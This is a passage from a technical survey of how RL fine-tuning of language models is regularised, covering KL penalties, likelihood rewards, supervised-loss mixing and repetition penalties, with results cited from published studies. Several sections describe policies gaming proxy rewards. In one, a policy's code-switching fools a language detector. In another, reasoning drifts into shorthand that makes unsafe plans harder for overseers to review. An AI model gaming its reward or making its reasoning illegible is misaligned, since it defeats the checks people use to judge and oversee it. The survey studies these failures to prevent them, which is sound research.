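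Some developers keep the penalty for at least part of their training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) trains on reasoning, agent tasks and general requests together, and uses a model to grade answers to the general requests against written criteria. It keeps a KL term and varies its strength by subject; a weak penalty or none works better in areas such as mathematics. It also uses PPO's ratio to correct its $k_3$ estimate for older samples.

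Whether to drop the KL penalty also depends on the starting model. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* argues that the case for removing the penalty often comes from work that starts with base models. Its own starting model already wrote coherent step-by-step reasoning, so it was worth keeping the trained model close to it.

Some training recipes drop the reference model and bring one back later. *GLM-5* reports that training in several stages can erode skills learned earlier, and adds a final stage to recover them. In this stage, the policy writes responses, and each token's training signal is its log-probability under an earlier checkpoint minus its log-probability under the policy. This is the negative of the log-ratio in the KL penalty, so the final stage amounts to training on a KL penalty with no reward. Each checkpoint serves as the reference for the kinds of prompts it was trained on.

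### How language drifts without an anchor

A checker that looks only at the final answer places no requirement on the reasoning before it. The reasoning can turn into text that people struggle to follow, and then it becomes harder to review for signs of unsafe plans. Sullivan and Koller call this language drift. They define it as the KL divergence from human language to the model, averaged over prompts. Human language comes first in this definition, so drift is large when the model rarely produces what people would write. They prove three theorems about it:

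- Training that rewards only correct final answers sets no upper limit on language drift.
- Supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples does set a finite limit, because the model has to keep giving probability to those examples.
- For any cap on language drift, some looser cap allows a higher expected reward.

The first theorem shows that unlimited drift is possible, but not that it will happen. The third defines drift broadly enough to include the final answer as well as the reasoning, so it doesn't prove that readable reasoning must reduce performance. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time. A model that gives the wrong answer one time in a million has about 1.1 nats of drift, even if every line of its reasoning is clear, and the drift grows without limit as the chance of a wrong answer approaches zero. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that all the drift in the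 theorem can come from the answers. They reply that on problems people usually get wrong, a model that writes human-like faulty reasoning and then gives correct answers must be using the words in a different sense. That is plausible for some hard problems, but the theorem doesn't establish how much less readable the reasoning would become for a given gain in reward.

They also compared the two kinds of training by training three base models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. They used either supervised fine-tuning or the reinforcement learning method DAPO, with five random seeds for each combination. To test how readable the reasoning was, they cut it off at ten points and had three other small models predict the trained model's answer without seeing the question. In the table, a negative legibility difference means that the reasoning from reinforcement learning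 was harder to follow than that from fine-tuning.

| Base model | Accuracy before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Legibility difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 32% | 23% | −0.24 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 24% | 12% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 63% | 79% | 0.02 |

Accuracy before training counts problems where either the first or the last answer was right. On this measure, Qwen could already solve most problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma had to learn something new, and their language drifted. The differences were about the same (−0.28, −0.18 and 0.01) when Sullivan and Koller compared checkpoints with similar accuracy. Llama and Gemma models from different seeds also followed one another's reasoning less well after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning, which suggests that each run drifted in a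 different direction.

The explanation that new tasks cause drift fits these results, but it rests on one dataset and one model that did not drift. The fine-tuned models had also learned from written solutions, so their reasoning was more legible to begin with. Sullivan and Koller did not test whether a KL penalty would have kept the reasoning readable, and they say they have not yet tested the trade-off in their third theorem experimentally. They cite a 2025 paper by Jose on larger reasoning models, in which removing the illegible passages considerably harmed performance. At least some of the illegible text therefore seems to help the model reach its answer.

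### Rewarding a consistent language

A common form of drift is mixing languages within a chain of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early model trained this way, switched between English and Chinese. Sullivan and Koller recount that DeepSeek's researchers added a reward term for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning more readable but lowered performance.

*Magistral* reports a better result. In early experiments, the model mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. Mistral's researchers translated a tenth of their English problems into six other languages, and ran an automatic language classifier on the problem, the reasoning and the answer, after removing formulas and code. If all three were in the same language, the response got an extra 0.1 points, compared with 0.9 for a correct answer. The model then kept closely to the user's language, and its reasoning performance held up.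 How much a language reward reduces reasoning performance may therefore depend on the size of the reward and on the training data.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* also uses a language-consistency reward for reasoning and agent tasks. It reports that excluding very improbable tokens during sampling, and the same tokens when computing the update, helps keep the language consistent. This exclusion gives some of the protection of an anchor without a second model.

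A language reward is itself a proxy that a policy can exploit. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* shows how a model called M-Thinker responded to a mathematics question in Thai. The reasoning switches repeatedly between English and Chinese, but the language detector rated the whole response as Thai with a score above 0.999999. Checking smaller pieces of text would probably catch this case.

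A language detector won't catch text that stays in one language but turns into shorthand. One example from Sullivan and Koller, in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, is "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land," which means that only owners can merge.

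## Adding a likelihood term

The likelihood term in the general objective can be either of two different methods. A likelihood reward gives more reward to responses that a frozen language model finds probable. A supervised loss trains the policy to keep giving human-written text a high probability. The first method adds the left-hand quantity to the objective, and the second adds the right-hand one:

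$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log p_{\text{LM}}(y\mid x)\big]\qquad\qquad\mathbb{E}_{y\sim D}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

Here $p_{\text{LM}}$ is the frozen model and $D$ is a collection of human-written text. The likelihood reward penalizes gibberish directly, but a policy can raise it by writing text that is more predictable than anything a person would write. A policy can't exploit the supervised loss this way, because that loss is computed on the text in $D$ rather than on the policy's own output. For the same reason, the supervised loss discourages gibberish only indirectly.

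### Three forms of likelihood reward

Developers compute the reward in at least three ways. They can average the log-probabilities of the tokens, reward each token with its probability, or take $e^{-b\,\mathrm{NLL}}$, where NLL is the negative average log-probability and $b$ is a constant. The table compares the three rewards for responses in which every token has the same probability under the frozen model.

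| Reward | Very predictable text (0.9 per token) | Unusual text (0.01) | Gibberish (0.000001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | −0.1 | −4.6 | −13.8 |
| Token probability, or $e^{-b\,\mathrm{NLL}}$ with b = 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| $e^{-b\,\mathrm{NLL}}$ with b = 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.25 |

Token probability is poor at keeping out gibberish because it scores predictable text 0.89 higher than unusual text, but unusual text only 0.01 higher than gibberish. The average log-probability and the exponential form with a small $b$ both separate unusual text from gibberish much better.

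Upadhyay, Sudhakar and Maheswaran (2022), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Controlled Text Generation*, trained a model to rewrite sentences in another style, for example turning a negative review into a positive one. Each token earned a fluency reward equal to its probability under a GPT model they had fine-tuned on the training sentences. This reward had a weight of 0.5, compared with 2.0 for style and 1.0 for preserving the content.

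Reinforcement learning raised human ratings of fluency from 3.17 to 4.40 out of 5 on a task of making sentences more or less formal. But Upadhyay and colleagues did not train a model without the fluency reward, so the other two rewards may explain part of the gain. In a separate comparison on the same task, the outputs were far more predictable under a GPT-2 model than human rewrites were, with a perplexity (the exponential of the NLL) of 27.9 compared with 91.9. Raters still judged the human rewrites more fluent, at 4.42 compared with 4.10.

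More recently, Deng and Ji (2025), in *Multi-Reward GRPO Fine-Tuning for De-biasing Large Language Models*, used the exponential form when training Llama 3.1 to give less discriminatory answers about people's region, ethnicity or occupation in China. A small language model supplied the fluency reward, which made up 15% of a score for the form of the answer. Fairness rose from 0.74 to 0.93, while fluency fell only from 0.88 to 0.87.

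It is hard to attribute this result to the fluency reward because Deng and Ji also limited answers to 64 tokens, included a length term and a repetition penalty, and did not test what happened without the fluency reward. They also don't report their value of $b$, which determines how much the reward distinguishes ordinary text from gibberish.

### Why the most probable text is often dull or repetitive

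Suppose ordinary text has an average log-probability of −3 nats per token under the frozen model, so a 100-token answer has a total of −300. A loop of the same length that repeats one phrase might average −0.1 nats per token, for a total of −10. If the developer adds the total log-probability to the reward with a weight of 0.02, this term gives the loop 5.8 more points than the ordinary answer. If the reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 1, the ordinary answer would have to score almost six standard deviations higher to make up the difference.

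Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) showed in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that a real language model gives such loops a very high probability. They used GPT-2 Large to generate 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each of several methods. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token. Beam search looks further ahead by keeping the most probable partial texts at each step, here 16. Pure sampling draws each token from the model's full distribution, and nucleus sampling does the same after removing the least probable tokens. The table shows how predictable each kind of text was, how often it ended in a phrase repeated at least three times, and what reward it would earn in the exponential form with $b=1$.

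| Text | Perplexity | Nats per token | Ends in a loop | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 2.5 | 0.28% | 0.08 |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 2.6 | 0.36% | 0.08 |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 3.1 | 0.22% | 0.04 |
| Beam search | 1.48 | 0.4 | 28.94% | 0.68 |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 0.4 | 73.66% | 0.67 |

Pure sampling often produced incoherent text, but it would lose only 0.04 points relative to human writing. Greedy decoding would gain almost 0.6 points, even though nearly three-quarters of its passages ended in loops. A policy trained on this reward would therefore gain much more from becoming predictable than from avoiding incoherence.

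Loops are probable because each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more likely. Holtzman and colleagues found this effect for the vast majority of the phrases they tested, whatever their length, and even for phrases made of randomly sampled tokens. A likelihood reward can therefore favour gibberish. A nonsense phrase is very improbable the first time, but later copies become probable if the policy keeps repeating it.

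Even without loops, the most probable text tends to be dull. People rarely choose the most predictable next word many times in a row, and Holtzman and colleagues suggest that speakers do this to avoid stating the obvious. They doubted that larger models trained the same way would solve the problem. But their measurements come from GPT-2, and current models may loop at quite different rates.

These results are about searching for probable text, but reinforcement learning on a likelihood reward moves the policy towards the same kind of text. How far it moves depends on the weight of the likelihood reward and on whether the other rewards penalise dull or repetitive answers. A KL penalty doesn't have this bias, because it also contains an entropy bonus. Writing ordinary text as often as the reference model does adds nothing to the penalty, but a policy that always wrote the 100-token loop would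 have a divergence of 10 nats.

### Why the most probable text can be empty

Every token has a probability below one, so adding a token lowers the total log-probability. A reward based on this total therefore favours short answers. If the frozen model assigns a probability of one in a thousand to stopping immediately, an empty answer has a total log-probability of −6.9 nats, which is higher than even that of the 100-token loop.

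*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) measured this effect in machine translation. Beam search isn't guaranteed to find the most probable translation, so Stahlberg and Byrne used an exact search. Their program extended one partial translation at a time and abandoned it as soon as its log-probability fell below that of the best complete translation found so far. This never discards the most probable translation, because adding words can't raise the log-probability.

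When a model was used to translate 2,169 English sentences into German, its most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of them. Beam search never returned an empty translation, because it failed to find the most probable one in more than half the cases. Replacing beam search with a search that always found the most probable translation cut the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, from 30.3 to 2.1. With a larger and better model, the most probable translation was still empty for 25.8% of sentences.

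A model can give the empty translation a higher probability than any other while giving almost all of its probability to non-empty translations, because that probability is spread over a huge number of possible wordings. A good 30-token translation at 0.4 nats per token has a negative log-probability of 12 nats, whereas an empty one with a probability of only 1 in 22,000 has a negative log-probability of 10. Long sentences have more possible wordings, and the most probable translation was empty for almost all sentences of more than 40 tokens.

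The problem also occurs outside translation. When Holtzman and colleagues widened their beam search to 64 or more partial texts, GPT-2 tended to stop right after the prompt.

### Normalising for length

Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens removes the advantage of short answers. When Stahlberg and Byrne did this on about half of their test sentences, the most probable translations had roughly the right length and their BLEU score rose from 27.2 to 36.4. Ordinary beam search without the correction scored 37.0, so the most probable translations were still no better than those an imperfect search found.

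For open-ended writing, length normalisation can replace a bias toward short outputs with a bias toward repetitive ones. Suppose a ten-token phrase has a negative log-likelihood of 3 nats per token the first time it appears and 0.05 in each later copy. The average is 0.35 nats per token after ten copies and 0.08 after a hundred, so a longer loop gets a higher reward. Translation is less prone to this because the source sentence limits what the output can contain.

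Adding up token probabilities also favours longer answers, since every token adds a positive amount. Upadhyay and colleagues avoided this by crediting each token only with its own reward. Ordinary PPO also credits each token with the rewards of later tokens, so a developer who combines it with token probability could end up rewarding long, predictable answers.

### Capping the reward at the human level

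Holtzman and colleagues argue that good generated text should have about the same perplexity as human text, not the lowest possible perplexity. A developer can apply this idea by capping the reward:

$$F(y)=\min\big(\bar\ell(y),\,-h\big)$$

where $\bar\ell(y)$ is the average log-probability of the response and $h$ is the average cost of human text in nats per token. With $h=2.5$, ordinary writing and a loop at 0.1 nats per token both get −2.5. The policy gains nothing by becoming more predictable than people are, and it still loses reward for gibberish.

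The cap removes the reward for looping but doesn't penalise it, so a loop that the reward model overrates would still score well. Using $-|\bar\ell(y)+h|$ instead would penalise text for being either too surprising or too predictable. The human level $h$ depends on the kind of text and on the model that measures it. Upadhyay and colleagues report that human rewrites had a perplexity of 57.7 for reviews and 91.9 for the formality task. A developer should therefore set $h$ by running the frozen model on human answers to similar prompts.

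Bad text can still have a normal average likelihood. If 80% of a response is a loop at 0.1 nats per token and 20% is gibberish at 12.1, the average is 2.5, the same as for human web text. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) includes a sampling method designed to produce low-quality text with the same perplexity as human text. A policy trained against a reward model might learn to produce similar text.

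Capping each token's reward separately would stop loops from offsetting gibberish, but it would again favor dull writing. Suppose half the tokens in a human text have log-likelihoods of −0.5 nats and half have −4.5. If each token's reward is capped at −2.5, the text averages −3.5, while a dull text whose tokens never fall below −2.5 gets −2.5. A likelihood reward in any of these forms therefore needs a separate check on repetition.

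### Training on human text at the same time

The supervised loss avoids these problems because the policy doesn't choose the text used to compute it. The developer adds this loss, the ordinary one from supervised fine-tuning or pretraining, to the reinforcement-learning objective. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, minimising it also minimises the KL divergence from the human text distribution to the policy, because the two differ only by a constant.

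The likelihood term corresponds to the reversed direction of KL, which earlier sections showed is weak against gibberish. Suppose a policy writes gibberish half the time and matches human writing perfectly the other half. Every human text is then half as probable as it should be, which adds only 0.69 nats to the loss per response, regardless of length.

The earlier four-output example shows what this means for training. Output A is a good answer with a reward of 2, and D is gibberish that the reward model scores at 8. Suppose A is the human-written example, there is no KL penalty, and the supervised loss has weight γ. If the policy gives A probability $p$ and D the rest, the objective is

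$$2p+8(1-p)+\gamma\log p$$

This is highest at $p=\gamma/6$, for $\gamma \le 6$. At $\gamma = 1$, the policy writes the good answer 17% of the time and gibberish the other 83%. The supervised loss keeps the good answer from disappearing but does not remove the gibberish.

The supervised loss works better alongside a KL penalty. At β = 0.4, the KL penalty alone leaves gibberish with 90% of the probability, and adding the supervised loss with γ = 1 reduces this to 26%. A real policy may benefit more than this calculation suggests. Its responses all depend on the same weights, so training on human text can also improve its other responses.

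### Mixed training for summaries

An early and clear test comes from Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*. They trained a model to summarise news articles, with ROUGE-L as the reward. This score compares a summary with a human-written one by finding the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order. It can rise without the summary becoming more readable, so they combined the two kinds of training in one loss:

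$$L_{\text{mixed}}=w\,L_{\text{RL}}+(1-w)\,L_{\text{human}},\qquad w=0.9984$$

For the first part, the model writes one summary by sampling and another by greedy decoding. Training makes the sampled summary more probable if it scores higher than the greedy one and less probable if it scores lower, by an amount proportional to the difference in score. The second part, $L_{\text{human}}$, is the negative log-probability of the human summary.

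The weight of 0.9984 is multiplied by the difference in score, which is usually small, so the human summary still matters. If the sampled summary beats the greedy one by 0.02, its log-probability has a weight of about 0.02 in the loss, compared with 0.0016 for the human summary. That is a ratio of about 12 to 1, whereas the ratio of the original weights is 624 to 1. The human summary also pushes the model in a consistent direction, while much of the effect of individual samples cancels out.

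For each of 100 articles, five people rated the summaries from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had written them. ROUGE-1 in the table measures single-word overlap over the full test set.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human summaries only | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward only | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on the reward had the best ROUGE-1 score and by far the least readable summaries. One ends in fragments, including "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." That summary still scored higher on ROUGE-1 than the other two models' summaries of the same article. Mixed training achieved about half of the gain in ROUGE-1 but produced the most readable and relevant summaries.

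These results show that a supervised loss can prevent partly broken text, at least with a crude reward and human answers to the same prompts. They are weaker evidence about loops, because Paulus and colleagues also blocked repeated three-word sequences when generating the test summaries. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization* (2019) warns that a pure ROUGE reward can make text too repetitive and less fluent. Its baseline is the same mixed loss, with a weight of 0.998 or 0.9984 depending on the dataset.

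A better reward doesn't necessarily make the human examples less useful. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) replaced ROUGE with a more sensible metric and got a better model with a lower $w$, which gave the human summaries more weight. But the best $w$ also depends on the scale of the reward, so it doesn't directly measure how much a developer should trust the reward.

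### InstructGPT's pretraining mix

OpenAI used a supervised loss for a different purpose in InstructGPT. After reinforcement learning, the model followed instructions better but did worse on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. The researchers called this loss of ability an "alignment tax". To reduce it, they mixed in text from GPT-3's original pretraining data. As *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes, they added this term to the usual objective of reward minus KL penalty:

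$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

Here $z$ is a piece of pretraining text. The researchers set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8. For each small batch, the program computed the PPO gradient and then the pretraining gradient, multiplied the pretraining gradient by γ, and added the two. Training used eight pretraining examples for every response the policy generated.

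The value of γ is specific to this code and this reward scale. In the summarisation work of Paulus and colleagues, the likelihood term on human text had 0.0016 times the weight of the reward term, so the two coefficients differ by a factor of about 17,000. A developer can't copy either one and has to search for a value that preserves the quality of the language while still letting the reward rise.

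The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included a few worked examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reasoning about passages (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

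The mix recovered most of the lost performance on all four tests, including more than three-quarters of the loss on SQuADv2 without worked examples. It had little effect on how much labellers liked the model's answers, which suggests that it protected skills outside the training prompts more than it improved responses to those prompts. The experiments did not test whether the mix prevents gibberish.

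Keeping internet text probable also has disadvantages. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the share of answers that were both true and informative fell from 75.2% with plain PPO to 68.9% with the mix, possibly because the pretraining data contain the same misconceptions. The extra text also doubled the training time.

With the smallest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, γ had to be at least 20 to recover the performance lost on SQuADv2 and DROP. Raising γ lowered the reward on validation prompts, but its exact value hardly affected human ratings. The amount of pretraining text also mattered. With four pretraining examples per response instead of eight, the policy often became worse at predicting pretraining text as training went on. Using 32 gave better human ratings in early tests but took several times as long.

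The mix also seemed to make training more stable. Without it, every run of the 1.3- and 6-billion-parameter models with a learning rate above $8.05\times10^{-6}$ diverged, while runs with the mix were less sensitive to the learning rate. But when the researchers trained the smallest model for twice as long, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below them, even with the mix.

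### Whether a larger KL penalty could do the same job

The researchers tested whether a stronger KL penalty, which would be simpler than a second stream of data, could replace the pretraining mix. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, they removed the mix, used GPT-3 as the reference model and raised β as far as 2.0, 100 times its usual value. Scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply.

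A likely reason is that the two terms cover different text. The KL penalty compares the policy with the reference only on the policy's responses to the training prompts, which were customers' requests. Those prompts may include few passages like the ones in DROP, so the policy can get worse on such passages without a large penalty. The pretraining mix covers a much wider range of text.

Alibaba had a somewhat different experience with its Qwen models. According to the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), with its reward model, a KL penalty coefficient of 0.04 was enough to protect common-sense knowledge and reading comprehension, but not mathematics and code. The developers also added pretraining text. Giving this text too much weight made the model learn less from the reward, while giving it too little barely protected the model's abilities. Whether a KL penalty is enough seems to depend on the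 reward model, the training prompts and the abilities the developer wants to keep.

The pretraining mix can't replace the KL penalty either, as InstructGPT's poor ratings at β = 0 showed.

### Guarding against reward errors in preference training

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu et al., 2024) gives a theoretical reason for adding a supervised loss when training on a fixed set of comparisons between responses, as in DPO. Many reward functions can fit the same comparisons, so a policy trained to maximize only one of them may be maximizing the wrong reward.

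The researchers instead look for a policy that does well even under a pessimistic reward function:

$$\max_\pi\min_r\;\Big\{L_{\text{pref}}(r)+\eta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\Big\}$$

The loss $L_{\text{pref}}(r)$ is small when $r$ fits the comparisons, and η sets the degree of pessimism. The baseline $\pi_b$ is a distribution over responses that the data cover well, such as the preferred ones. The minimum over $r$ selects a reward function that fits the data reasonably well but scores the policy as low as possible relative to the baseline. If the policy relies on a response that the data barely cover, such a function can give that response a low score.

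This looks difficult to compute, but it simplifies in three steps:

1. Under mild conditions, the maximum and minimum can change places, so the problem becomes a search for the reward function, with the best policy for each one.
2. For a given $r$, the best policy $\pi_r$ has the exponential form from earlier, and its reward minus the KL penalty equals $\beta\log Z$.
3. Rewriting the baseline's reward in terms of $\pi_r$, as in the earlier derivation, cancels $\beta\log Z$, which leaves $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\big[\log\frac{\pi_r(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\big]$.

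The reference model is fixed, so the quantity to minimise is

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)-\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_b}\big[\log\pi(y)\big]$$

plus a constant. The second term is an ordinary supervised loss on the baseline's responses. The method, which the researchers call Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO), therefore amounts to DPO with extra training on good responses. Others had already combined the two, but without this justification.

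The supervised loss corrects a weakness of DPO that changing β can't fix. DPO rewards a growing gap between the log-probabilities of the better and worse responses, and the gap can grow while both log-probabilities fall. If the better response drops by 10 nats and the worse one by 30, the DPO loss improves even though the better response is now 22,000 times less probable. The lost probability has to go to other responses, which may be bad. Liu and colleagues point out that β only scales the gradient from each comparison, whereas the supervised loss changes its direction.

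The paper's example has three responses, a, b and c, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. In the only comparison in the data, a is preferred to b. DPO reduces the probability of b to zero but does not determine how the rest is divided between a and c, so a policy that writes c half the time still minimises its loss. Adding the log-probability of a to the objective moves all the probability to a. This remedy is conservative, because the added supervised loss would also remove c if c were the best response.

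### What the guarantee assumes

Liu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their theoretical method falls short of any chosen comparison policy by at most about

$$C^2\sqrt{\frac{\mathcal{N}}{N}}$$

in true reward, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here $N$ is the number of comparisons, $\mathcal{N}$ measures the complexity of the set of possible reward functions, and $C$ is larger when the data cover the comparison policy's responses less well. Four times as much data halves the bound, but if $C$ doubles, it takes 16 times as much data to restore it.

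The proof assumes that the set of reward functions considered contains a true one, that people's choices follow the formula used to train reward models, and that the comparisons are independent samples. Coverage is the hardest condition to check. Language models can write so many different responses that $C$ could be huge for any policy much better than the data, and the bound would then guarantee very little.

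The researchers applied RPO to two series of Zephyr chat models with about 7 billion parameters. With plain DPO, the probability of the preferred responses fell substantially during training, and adding the supervised loss reduced this fall. The RPO models also did better than the DPO models on prompts similar to the training prompts and on two general chat benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0. These results support the mechanism, but the experiments didn't test whether RPO prevents gibberish.

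The argument doesn't carry over directly to PPO or GRPO with a learned reward. RPO doesn't fix one reward model, so the pessimistic choice of $r$ can lower the scores of unfamiliar responses. Ordinary RLHF uses a single fixed reward model. If that model overrates gibberish, a supervised loss competes with the inflated score without correcting it, as in the four-output example.

### Whether newer training still needs it

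Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes both the pretraining mix and a version of DPO with a supervised loss on the preferred response. That loss is divided by the response's length so that long responses don't dominate. But Lambert observes that developers often add regularisers other than the KL penalty to stabilise one generation of models, then drop them in the next.

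One reason to drop the supervised loss is that reinforcement learning may cause less forgetting than fine-tuning. Lambert describes a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which models trained with reinforcement learning did at least as well on new tasks as those trained with supervised fine-tuning, and lost much less of their earlier abilities. In a 2026 study by Shenfeld and colleagues, the amount of forgetting closely followed the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task, with an $R^2$ of 0.96. A model that stays close to its starting point may therefore need no pretraining text. InstructGPT's results with a strong KL penalty suggest that this doesn't always hold, so it is worth testing the old skills before removing the supervised loss.

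Drawing the human text from a narrow source could also make the policy less adaptable. Lambert reports an experiment by Chu and colleagues in which a model learned to navigate with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it from 80.8% to 1.3%. A small supervised loss on varied text is much milder than fine-tuning on one narrow task.

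## Penalising repetition

A policy can pad its answers with repeated phrases, and the other terms may reduce its reward only slightly. A likelihood reward may even favour a loop, because each copy of a phrase makes the next copy more probable. A KL penalty does penalise loops, but the 100-token loop in the previous section has a divergence of only 10 nats, which lowers the reward by 0.1 points at β = 0.01. Many developers therefore subtract reward for repeated sequences. This works well against exact loops, but a badly chosen penalty can lower accuracy by several points.

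### Measuring repetition

An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words or tokens. The usual measure of repetition in a response is

$$\mathrm{rep}_n(y)=1-\frac{\text{number of different }n\text{-grams in }y}{\text{total number of }n\text{-grams in }y}$$

"The cat sat on the mat", written twice in a row, has 12 words and therefore 10 three-word sequences. Four sequences, such as "the cat sat", occur twice, and two more span the join between the sentences. Only 6 of the 10 sequences are different, so the score is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. The table compares this with other short texts.

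| Text | Three-word sequences | Different ones | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "easily" written ten times | 8 | 1 | 0.88 |
| "the cat sat on the mat" written twice | 10 | 6 | 0.40 |
| First verse of "London Bridge Is Falling Down" | 15 | 10 | 0.33 |
| "the cat sat on the mat a feline was resting upon the rug" | 11 | 11 | 0 |

The nursery rhyme scores almost as high as the doubled sentence, although its repetition is deliberate. The last text also makes the same point twice, but it scores zero because it uses different words.

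The score depends heavily on $n$. For the doubled sentence it is 0.58 with single words, 0.40 with three-word sequences, 0.14 with six-word sequences and zero with sequences of seven words or more. Single words are a poor choice, because even one copy of the sentence scores 0.17 for using "the" twice.

Some developers instead measure the share of tokens that belong to a repeated n-gram. With $n=3$ and words as tokens, the doubled sentence scores 0.5 if only the second copy counts and 1.0 if both do. A penalty weight tuned for one measure may therefore be far too strong for another.

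### Penalties applied during sampling

Many text-generation programs have a setting that is also called a repetition penalty. When the program chooses the next token, this setting lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. It doesn't change the model's weights, so a model that tends to loop will do so again once the setting is off. A training-time penalty changes the weights so that the policy itself becomes less likely to loop.

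*Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) compared three such settings on two open reasoning models, QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The first was the repetition penalty that Keskar and colleagues proposed in 2019, which makes every token that has already appeared less likely and applies the same penalty whether the token has appeared once or a hundred times. At low temperatures, where sampling nearly always picks the most probable token, up to about 4% of answers still ended in loops. Raising the strength from the standard 1.2 to 1.5 caused QwQ-32B to break down in at least 62% of its answers to a set of graduate-level science questions at every temperature tested. A strong penalty also suppresses tokens that any text needs, such as spaces and full stops.

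The second setting, the frequency penalty, grows with the number of times a token has appeared. At a strength of 0.3, it subtracts 30 from the logit of a comma that has appeared 100 times, which makes the comma practically impossible to choose. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens, so they soon run into this problem. QwQ-32B repeated one token until the penalty became too large, then picked another token and repeated that.

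Ginart and colleagues designed the third setting, which is based on methods for compressing computer files. It searches the previous 512 tokens for a match to the most recent text and makes the token that would continue the match less likely. The effect is stronger for longer and more recent matches. This reduced loops to effectively zero without lowering test scores, and slowed generation by at most 0.55%. The researchers expect it to do worse when a user wants repetition, for example the letter "a" 100 times.

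These settings are useful in deployment, but they cause problems if a developer leaves them on while generating responses for training. The responses then come from a different distribution than the policy's own, which makes the probability ratios in PPO and GRPO wrong unless the training code corrects for it. The policy also produces few loops during training, so it learns little about avoiding them.

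### Choosing the length, threshold and weight

A common form of the training-time penalty subtracts

$$\lambda\,\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{rep}_n(y)-\tau\big)$$

from the reward of a response, where τ is the amount of repetition allowed for free. With $n=3$, τ = 0.2 and λ = 1, the doubled sentence loses 0.2 points.

A small $n$ catches short repeated phrases, but also ordinary ones such as "in order to". A large $n$ avoids penalising these ordinary phrases and still catches loops, but it takes longer. When a policy repeats a phrase of $p$ tokens in a loop, the first repeated n-gram is complete after $n+p$ tokens. With $n=40$, the penalty for looping a ten-token phrase begins at the fifth copy. If the same phrase appears five times with different text in between, the policy receives no penalty.

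The threshold τ matters because ordinary writing contains some repetition, and a long answer usually contains proportionally more than a short one. With a small $n$ and no threshold, the penalty partly penalises length. A sensible way to set τ is to measure the repetition in good answers of similar length to similar prompts.

The weight of the repetition penalty should depend on the difference in reward between a good answer and a bad one. If the penalty can exceed that difference, training may favour a wrong answer that avoids repetition over a correct one that repeats itself.

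A developer also has to choose between one deduction for the whole response and a deduction for each repeated token. A score for the whole response can miss a short loop. If a 1,000-token answer ends in a 100-token loop, the repetition score is only about 0.1, which may be below the threshold for a deduction. If the deduction does apply, it lowers the reward for all 1,000 tokens, including the 900 before the loop. Deductions for individual tokens avoid both problems. They are easy to add in PPO, which uses a reward for each token, but standard GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit.

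### A length reward that led to padding

In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) needed a repetition penalty because of another term in their reward. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on long worked solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, then trained it on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning. When they rewarded only correct answers, responses grew until they hit the 16,000-token context limit, and accuracy fell because the model ran out of space before finishing.

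To control length, they made the reward depend on it:

| Answer | Reward if very short | Reward near the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2 | +1 |
| Wrong | −10 | 0 |

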